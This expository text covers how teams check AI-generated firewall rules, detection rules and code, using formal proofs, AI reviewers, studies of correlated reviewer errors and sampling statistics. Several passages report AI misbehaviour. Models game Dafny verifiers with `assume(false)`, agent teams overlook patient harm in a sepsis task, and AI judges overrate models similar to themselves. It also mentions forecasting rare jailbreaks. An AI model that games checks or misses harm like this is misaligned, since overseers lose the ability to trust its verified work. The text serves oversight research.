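The `requires` line restricts the input to non-empty lists. The `ensures` lines specify that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Dafny turns the code and these lines into formulas, and a solver checks whether any permitted list leads to a wrong result.

For the loop, Dafny also needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the numbers examined so far. If it holds at the start and each pass preserves it, it also holds at the end, when the loop has examined the whole list. Finding good invariants used to take experts a lot of time, and language models can now do much of that work.

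*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write code and its proof from a formal specification. It contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (where the person or model writing the proof usually spells out more of it). Models generally got five attempts and saw the error messages from each. *AlgoVeri* (2026) is a harder test that uses 77 classical algorithms with the same specifications in all three languages.

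| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Newer systems do much better. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best single model in the 2025 study solved 15.3%, while *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 74.1% with Claude 4.5 Opus. The comparison is not exact because WybeCoder ran 16 agents for up to 32 turns each and also counted a task as solved if the agent proved that the specification could not be met. By 29 October 2026, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formal proofs in mathematics.

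Whole programs remain harder to verify than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-part projects with 2,705 specifications. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. The unproved specifications matter for security because a program that meets most of its specifications can still contain a flaw that violates another.

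Companies have begun to use models to verify real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes over three million lines of Lean that verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. A program checks every step of these proofs, so people don't need to read them, but someone still has to read the statements they prove.

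### Empty and weak specifications

A program can pass a verifier because its specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a standard set of small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answer.

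Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` line that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Another 3.4% had `ensures` lines that did not, though these may still have been meaningful. The earlier system's prompt never asked for such lines, so the result reflects that prompt and the choice to count acceptances more than what the model could do.

An `ensures` line can also be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the specification for the function that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero. The verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

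They then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some failures may be due to weak specifications, faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or faults in the tests.

Direct checks of the specifications revealed more problems. The researchers turned each `ensures` condition into a small program that should accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. They also checked whether the specification allowed the right inputs. Of 1,316 programs that had a complete proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed these checks. The other 781 programs gave the right answers in the tests, but their specifications did not properly describe the task.

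Models can also cheat the verifier. Dafny accepts the line `assume(false)`, which tells it to treat a contradiction as true, and it can then prove anything. Bursuc and colleagues blocked this and similar tricks. In the Vero benchmark, 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to complete were ones the grader rejected for cheating. People can also accept an empty result by mistake, without any cheating. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post about another verified language, describes once accepting a submission for which the prover had made no checks, then adding a rule that fails any such submission.

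The firewall's specification can also be empty. Suppose guests use two ranges, 10.9.0.0/16 and 192.168.0.0/16, and the specification forbids connections whose source is in the first range *and* the second. No address is in both, so the specification forbids nothing, and the solver would approve any firewall, even one that let everyone in. GPT-4 confused "and" with "or" in the same way in its router filter.

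A proof can pass vacuously if the model already rules out the forbidden case. To catch this, a team can first use the solver to check whether that case is possible. It can also use mutation testing on the specification, for example by deleting a rule that blocks guests and confirming that the proof now fails.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Supporters of formal proof reply that a short specification is much easier to review than long code. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central property fits in one line:

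decompress(compress(data)) = data

A person can read and understand this property in seconds, however long the program is. But a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The property also doesn't cover harmful files that an attacker made without using the compressor, and security flaws in such programs often arise in handling these files. Reviewers need to notice both gaps, though neither is visible in the property's text.

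The firewall gives the reply partial support. "No guest can connect" is one line, and it stays one line if the firewall grows from three rules to 3,000. Reviewing it would save a great deal of reading. However, a firewall that refused every connection would satisfy it too. To rule that out, the specification also has to state what should work:

- company machines other than guests can reach port 22
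- everyone except guests can reach port 443
- nobody can make any other connection

With these lines, the specification is at least as long as the three rules, but it is still easier to review because the order of the lines doesn't matter and an administrator can judge each one separately. A specification therefore saves a lot of review work when a team wants to exclude a few dangerous cases from a long configuration, and little when it wants to describe a short configuration completely.

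The administrator also has to know that guests use 10.9.0.0/16, because a proof doesn't remove the oracle problem. If a model took the wrong range from an old document and used it in both the rules and the specification, the proof would still succeed.

Plain English also makes specifications hard to check. Brown and colleagues note that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to all or only some of the hosts in each set. Even "public access" needs a careful definition. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS calls a policy public if it grants access beyond a limited number of trusted parties. If each internet address counted as a separate party, a policy that grants access to a single large office could look public.

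Experts who review specifications still miss errors. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. For Vero, reviewers checked every specification by hand, but agents could also submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a specification that is consistent but too weak.

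### What the model leaves out

A proof applies to a model of the system, and an attacker can use whatever the model omits. The firewall formula contains only an address and a port, so the proof still holds if a guest takes control of an employee's laptop and logs in from a permitted address.

Models of routers can be wrong in less obvious ways. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's errors came from undocumented behaviour. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter its neighbour's messages with a list that nobody has defined, and manufacturers don't document whether the router then accepts everything or nothing. The Batfish team began testing such cases on emulated routers, which greatly reduced the errors but did not guarantee that none remained.

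A thorough analysis can also report too much. If an engineer asks whether host A can always reach service B, Batfish may find that a firewall drops packets from A with a forged source address. That is a valid counterexample, but the engineer doesn't care about it, and many such reports can make a real fault easy to miss.

The recent proofs about software narrow the gap between the formal model and the code that runs. Anthropic's proofs cover compiled code and Google DeepMind's Signal proof goes down to machine instructions, so neither has to assume that a compiler translated the source code correctly. They still depend on the program that checks them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, mentions a bug in Lean that could have let it accept a false proof. The post concludes that a Lean check is valuable evidence, but AI-written Lean code needs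 further tests first.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar argument about software. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude restate a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real, but say the exercise didn't establish that the rest of the code was correct. Finding bugs this way can help a team even if the team never completes a specification.

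### Detection rules

Proof helps least with detection rules, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of malicious behaviour. Some attacks also look exactly like normal activity in the logs. For example, when a Windows machine account deletes Defender's scheduled tasks, the cause may be an upgrade or an intruder. If both produce identical logged fields, no formula over those fields can tell them apart.

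For some individual flaws, it is possible to define what counts as an attack. For the Jira rule, an attack could be any request that makes the add-on open a file outside its folder. But proving that the rule catches every such request would require modeling how Jira decodes web addresses, including forms like `%2e%2e%2f`, and how the add-on turns those addresses into file names. Every other flaw would require similar work.

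A solver could more easily compare two versions of a rule, as Zelkova compares two policies. When a maintainer adds an exclusion, the solver could look for an event that the old version matches and the new one misses. For the Defender rule, it might return an event in which a machine account deletes a task, and the maintainer could decide whether missing that event was acceptable. The solver could also find rules that can never match because their conditions contradict each other. It would not find a rule that never fires because its data doesn't reach the SIEM, unless the model included the SIEM's log sources and field names.

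## Using AI models as reviewers

When nobody can write a formal specification, as with most detection rules, a team can use an AI reviewer, which is a language model that judges another model's output or looks for faults in it. Like a human expert, it can work from a plain description. RuleForge's judge is one example, and Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer AI reviewers for ordinary code. Their output is an opinion, so they can miss real faults and report ones that don't exist.

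### What a reviewer reads and reports

The simplest AI reviewer gets only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. This is fast, but a fault can depend on code that the change didn't touch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in isolation. A change made one function expect a different kind of table number, but older, unedited code still passed it the previous kind. For some tables, the function would open the wrong one. A reviewer has to search the whole repository, which holds all of the project's code, to find the older code.

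The reviewer returns a list of findings, usually with a location and an explanation for each, or an empty list. Its instructions determine how sure it has to be before it reports something. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into its coding agent Codex, and value a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_checking − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

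where each C is a cost. Suppose a correct finding saves two hours, any finding takes ten minutes to check, and a false one costs another 20 minutes in lost patience. A finding is then worth reporting if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the fault would lead to a break-in that takes 500 hours to clean up, a 0.1% chance is enough. The formula therefore supports a strict reviewer for ordinary bugs and a far more talkative one for serious security flaws. It also gives a reviewer that reports nothing a score of zero, however many faults it missed.

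### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

The AI reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues traded some recall for precision because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

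Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a loose measure of precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, and it does not measure missed bugs. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug. The rate is 55% whether the reviewer comments on 20 of them and authors act on 11 comments, or it comments on 80 and authors act on 44. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself, and the 52.7% figure does not show how many of those were sound.

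To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found many of the serious ones even with little computing time, but this test excludes any bug the earlier reviewer missed. The reviewer also found more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. This may be because the same underlying model both wrote and reviewed Codex's code, although the two kinds of code could also differ in difficulty. Authors acted on 46% of comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, and they warn teams not to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

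### CriticGPT

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off between recall and precision a year earlier with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that they would rank highly. They had a firm basis for ranking because they already knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

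CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than programmers paid to review the same code. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. One of CriticGPT's comments pointed out that a function meant to open files only inside `/safedir` checked only that a file's path began with that text, the same mistake the plexus-utils developers had made.

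CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. Programmers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The code in these tests was short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files.

### Recall on real security faults

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SecPRBench, from 265 real code changes linked to vulnerabilities in nine projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes introduced a vulnerability, and a few were failed attempts to fix one. Each reviewer gets the change, its description and the repository, with no hint of what is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 then compares the reviewer's findings with a reference built from public security records, and credits a finding only if it explains the actual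 cause.

Eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The best four (Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5) each found 74% to 78% and did not differ significantly. Even these models missed more than a fifth of the flaws when given the change that contained them.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. One nine-line change to curl left a request pointing at memory that the program could already have released. All eight reviewers reported something in that file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake. A developer who followed that advice could easily leave the real flaw in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces another benchmark that scores the diagnosis separately from the verdict. Yang and colleagues note that its reviewers often blocked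 a bad change without identifying the flaw.

A comment on the right file is also weak evidence that a model found the flaw. When the models reviewed the same changes with the flaw repaired, 75% of the reviews still reported something in a file connected with it. Some of those findings may be other real bugs, and SecPRBench doesn't measure precision.

On SecPRBench, recall averaged 73% for memory errors but only 52% for logic errors. It also fell from 70% when the cause was in one file to 39% when it spanned five or more. SecPRBench doesn't include detection rules or firewall settings, but these don't contain memory errors, so the 52% figure is probably the better guide to them.

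The tools and instructions around a model also change how much it reports. GPT-5.6 sol found 55.8% of the flaws when it reviewed the changes directly, but 47.5% inside OpenAI's Codex Security tool, mostly because it more often returned nothing. On the 260 changes that Anthropic's Defending Code tools completed, they raised the share of flaws Claude Opus 5.5 found from 73.8% to 81.5%, the average number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4, and the median cost from $0.35 to $3.65.

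#### Silent reviews at Airbnb

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed in its own code. The tests used the instructions from Airbnb's working reviewer, which tell the model to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. On 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%.

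In most of the misses, the models reported nothing at all. Opus 4.7 returned nothing on 90% of the vulnerabilities it missed, and in 12 of the 40 reviews it opened no files. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line parameter or an edit to a configuration file, which looked harmless in the diff. The same models found 37% to 71% of 49 vulnerabilities when Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri told them to audit the repository thoroughly. That is a better result, but the task differed as well as the instructions. Each result comes from one run and was scored by GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested.

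#### Making faults easier to see

A team can also adapt the code to the reviewer. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) hid 11 backdoors (deliberate security faults) in a Python program of about 500 lines and had a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, look for them. A second version did the same job but followed strict coding rules. Functions had to declare exactly what values they accept and return, most data could not be changed once created, and each module stated the conditions its code must preserve. Winninger also tried giving the reviewer a 200-line tool that looks up these descriptions.

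| Program and tools | Backdoors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 100% |
| Ordinary code, lookup tool | 9 of 11 | 100% |
| Strict code | 9 of 11 | 88.9% |
| Strict code, lookup tool | 10 of 11 | 95.7% |

The largest gain came from three backdoors that broke a rule covering the whole program. The reviewer found none of them in the ordinary code without the tool, but found all three in the strict code, where the rule appeared next to the function it governed. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. Each backdoor accounts for nine percentage points. With an earlier prompt, the reviewer did better on the ordinary code (5 of 8) than on the strict code with the tool (4 of 8).

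### When reviewers miss the same faults

If one reviewer misses 10% of faults, it seems natural to add two more. Three reviewers who err independently would all miss the same fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose 5% of faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because the necessary information is missing from what they read. With m for each reviewer's miss rate, s for the share that nobody can see and n for the number of reviewers, they jointly miss

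s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))ⁿ

For m = 10%, s = 5% and n = 3, this is 5.01%, about 50 times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 5%. In the earlier example of a system that writes 25 faulty rules a day, three independent reviewers would let through one faulty rule every 40 days, while three with the shared blind spot would let through about 50 in the same period.

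Measurements look more like the second case. In SecPRBench, multiplying the eight models' miss rates predicts that all eight would miss about 0.05 of the 265 flaws, but they all missed the same 23. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the gap comes from similar training, hard flaws, or errors in the reference answers and scoring.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

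Shared errors are especially harmful when one model judges another, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

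Some agreement between good models is unavoidable. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. All nine of their judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike. A reviewer related to the generator can therefore miss the same misunderstandings that the generator can carry into its own tests.

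The models in those two studies are old, but the pattern has persisted. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models choose the better of two answers. They summarised each panel by its effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ = 0 every judge counts fully, and with ρ = 1 the whole panel is worth one judge. On the same 400 pairs of answers, they found:

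| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

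GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small open models roughly doubled the effective number of judges in the six-model panel, a measure of how much evidence the votes carry, because strong and weak models shared few errors. But the three strong models alone had the most accurate majority vote, so a team can't use the effective number as a substitute for accuracy. The judges were comparing chatbot answers, and the correlations between their errors could differ for security rules, configurations and code.

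Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors.

### Teams of agents

Extra reviewers add less than expected partly because they share blind spots. Each agent may also leave the checking to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

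Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview copies had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on one task, therefore don't predict how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

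In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but much less of the gap in the news task. Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help. Neither did dedicated reviewers, reviews by the manager, or telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

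In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and this remedy closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. A team of agents writing detection rules could fail in the same way. One agent might approve the syntax and another the logic, while nobody runs the rule in the SIEM.

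### Making reviewers more independent

Using models from different families is the easiest step, but the benefit shrinks after the first few. The best model on SecPRBench found 207 of the 265 flaws, and the top three, each from a different company, together found 238. The other five models added only four more. A newer model can make an older one from the same company nearly redundant. GPT-6 sol missed only four of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found. Extra reviewers also give people more to read. The top three together filed almost ten findings per change, including duplicates.

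One model can catch faults that another misses. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 three times opened a file that used a well-known unsafe method of loading data and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged it. But Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found that all three models missed some types of fault. For example, the models missed the exposure of confidential fields because nothing in the code marks which fields are confidential. They also missed the use of outside libraries with known vulnerabilities, which a reviewer has to look up in a database.

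For these faults, giving one reviewer the missing information should help more than adding another that reads the same code. For a detection rule, this information could be the organisation's list of log sources and field names. A second reviewer could also judge the code without seeing the description of the change. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the way people describe a change can bias AI security reviewers.

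A team can also require each finding to come with a failure that somebody else can reproduce. This would be an exploit that still works after a patch, a connection that gets through a firewall when it should be blocked, or an attack that a detection rule misses. Yang and colleagues confirmed most of the flaws in SecPRBench this way, by running the same input on the program before the change, after the change, and after the repair, and requiring the failure to occur only in the changed, unrepaired version. A program can do this checking, so ruling out an invented fault takes computing time rather than an expert's attention, and the reviewer can report much weaker suspicions.

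The requirement would also discard some real faults. Of the 265 cases in SecPRBench, 48 needed human judgment, often because running the program could not settle them. In one Firefox case, two parts of the program could use the same data at the same time. A test ran the relevant code, but the error detector reported nothing, and people confirmed the flaw by comparing the original code with the fix. A team could therefore act automatically on findings that reproduce and send the serious ones that don't to an expert.

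## Choosing which outputs people examine, and what a sample shows

Even when tests and AI reviewers do most of the checking, experts read some artifacts, and a team has to choose which ones. It should choose at random if it wants to measure how many artifacts in a batch are faulty, and choose those most likely to be faulty if it wants to catch as many as possible. If the system writes 500 rules a day, 25 of them faulty, and the expert can read 18, a random 18 would include about one faulty rule. The 18 that a good ranking rates most likely to be faulty could include several faulty ones, but would reveal little about the other 482.

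### What a clean sample proves

Acceptance sampling means inspecting a random part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it. Suppose a share p of the rules is faulty and an expert reads n of them. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that the expert finds no fault and accepts the batch is

P(accept) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of rules that are faulty | 18 read | 60 read | 300 read | 3,000 read |
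|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 83% | 55% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 5% |

One day's reading would approve a batch with one faulty rule in twenty 40% of the time. (The formula treats the batch as much larger than the sample. For 18 rules out of 500, the exact figure is 39%.)

The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which applies it to small medical trials, sets the chance of a clean sample to a chosen level, here 5%, and solves for p:

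p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a team checks 300 rules and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it needs 3,000 rules without a fault. At 18 rules a day, one expert would need 17 working days to check the first sample and 167 to check the second.

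The required sample size doesn't grow with the batch. Finding no faults in 300 sampled rules gives the same upper bound on the fault rate for 10,000 rules as for 10 million, which makes sampling attractive when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. But at a given fault rate, the number of faulty rules grows with the batch, so a 1% rate would mean 100,000 faulty rules in a batch of 10 million.

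A strict standard also rejects many good batches. If 0.1% of rules are faulty, a team that requires 300 sampled rules to be free of faults will reject the batch 26% of the time. If the team instead reads 474 rules and allows one fault, it gets the same protection against a 1% fault rate and accepts the good batch 92% of the time.

The rule of three does not use what the team knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that earlier knowledge is especially valuable when a sample contains no events, and that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a team's old generator has a well-measured fault rate of 3%, and the first 60 rules from a new one are all sound. The bound for the new generator is 5%, so a team that compared bounds would keep the old one. But if the new generator also had a 3% fault rate,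 all 60 rules would be sound only 16% of the time, so the new one is probably better.

#### Faults the reviewer doesn't see

Finding nothing may also mean that nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, recommends the rule of three but asks first how thorough the search for harm was. If a reviewer notices only a share s of the faults in front of them, the chance of a clean report is (1 − ps)ⁿ, and the bound becomes

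p ≈ 3/(ns)

If a reviewer notices 60% of faults, finding none in 300 rules puts an upper bound of about 1.7% on the fault rate. To bring the bound back to 1%, the team would need to review 500 rules without finding a fault. The 60% figure is not pessimistic, since radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* had caught 61% of the cancers in routine work.

The value of s can also differ between kinds of fault, which a single figure doesn't show. An expert who reads only the text of the Windows Defender rule can't tell that the organisation never collects the field it needs. For that fault s is zero, so clean readings put no bound on how common it is, however many there are. The team has to change what the expert sees, for instance by showing whether each rule's data reaches the SIEM.

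#### The population behind the sample

A bound applies only to the population the sample came from. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how much this matters at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 public chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and used an AI judge to look for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. By the rule of three, a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. No human team could read so many conversations, so s here describes the AI judge.

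They compared the results with estimates from the same models' real use. The rates estimated from old conversations were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, which they consider surprisingly accurate. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviour linked to tool use and long tasks, which the old conversations rarely contain, than for other behaviour. A team that samples detection rules faces the same problem whenever it changes its model or starts writing rules for a new kind of log.

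### Rare and severe faults

Suppose ten rules in a batch of 10,000 are so bad that an attacker could walk straight through. A random sample of 300 gives each of them a 3% chance of selection, so the chance that it includes at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

If the reviewer notices 60% of faults, the chance that they report at least one falls to 17%. The team would have to read about 2,600 rules for a 95% chance of including even one of the ten faulty rules, and it would still miss most of them. A sample that can establish the fault rate therefore does little to remove the faults. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for typing errors but disastrous for rules that protect an administrator's login.

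The same difficulty affects tests of AI models before release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a way to bypass a model's safety restrictions that fails in thousands of trials but works once in a million. The researchers try to forecast such events by extrapolating from far fewer trials, so they have to make an assumption about how rare cases relate to common ones. Ten bad rules with nothing in common would provide no pattern to extrapolate from.

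### Stratified samples

A team usually knows something about each artifact before an expert reads it. In stratified sampling, it divides the batch into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's share of the batch:

estimated fault rate = Σ W_g × p_g

W_g is the share of the batch in group g, and p_g is the share of faulty items in that group's sample.

Suppose an AI reviewer has doubts about 1,000 of 10,000 rules. Unknown to the team, 30% of those rules and 1% of the rest are faulty, or 3.9% overall. An expert can read 300 rules.

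| | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful rules read | about 30 | 100 |
| Other rules read | about 270 | 200 |
| Faulty rules found, on average | 12 | 32 |
| Standard error of the estimated fault rate | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. A random sample would need about 610 rules to match the stratified sample's standard error. The stratified sample also catches more than twice as many faults. It does better because people read more rules where the answer is uncertain and fewer where nearly all are sound.

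To estimate the overall fault rate, the team has to weight each group by its share of all the rules. Doubtful rules make up 10% of the total, and 30% of those sampled were faulty, compared with 1% of the rest, so the estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The unweighted rate of 10.7% (32 faulty rules among the 300 read) is too high because the expert deliberately read a larger share of the doubtful rules.

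### Correcting AI labels with human ones

An AI reviewer can label every rule in the batch, but its labels contain mistakes. Experts' labels are better, but they can supply only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them. With f = 1 for a rule that the AI calls faulty and y = 1 for a rule that the expert calls faulty, and 0 otherwise, the estimate for a batch of N rules and a random sample of n is

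estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first sum covers all the rules, and the second covers only those the expert read. The second term, which *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the rectifier, measures the average error in the AI's labels and corrects for it.

Suppose the AI calls 800 of 10,000 rules faulty, or 8%. Experts read 300 of the rules at random, including 21 that the AI called faulty. They clear two of the 21 and find eight faulty rules that the AI had passed, so the sample contains 27 faulty rules. The correction is (27 − 21)/300, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 10%. The experts' sample alone would have given 9%, because the AI had called only 7% of the sample faulty, compared with 8% of the whole batch. Using the AI's verdicts also reduces the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.1. Without them, experts would have to read about 700 rules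 to get the same precision.

Without the correction, intervals calculated from AI labels missed the true value in every application that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared several methods in simulations and found that Angelopoulos and colleagues' method gave valid intervals, while treating predictions as real data did not.

A poor AI reviewer can make the estimate worse. If the experts and the AI had disagreed on 30 of the 300 rules instead of 10, the standard error would have been 1.8 points, slightly more than with no AI. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the AI's labels less weight when they predict the experts' labels badly. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a method that also chooses which items people label, favouring those for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

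This method would suit a judge like RuleForge's, whose confidence scores were off by 17 percentage points on average. A few hundred expert readings could correct its estimate of how many rules in a batch are bad, but not its verdicts on individual rules, so the team still wouldn't know which ones are bad. The method also assumes the experts' labels are correct. If the experts and the AI both miss a kind of fault, y and f are both 0 and the correction doesn't include it.

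### Sampling what nobody flagged

Analysts examine the events a detection rule flags as part of their everyday work, which lets them measure the rule's precision. To estimate its recall, someone also has to examine events it didn't flag. Lawyers have the same problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant document. They use search terms or a trained classifier to find the likely ones, and the other side suspects that more remain.

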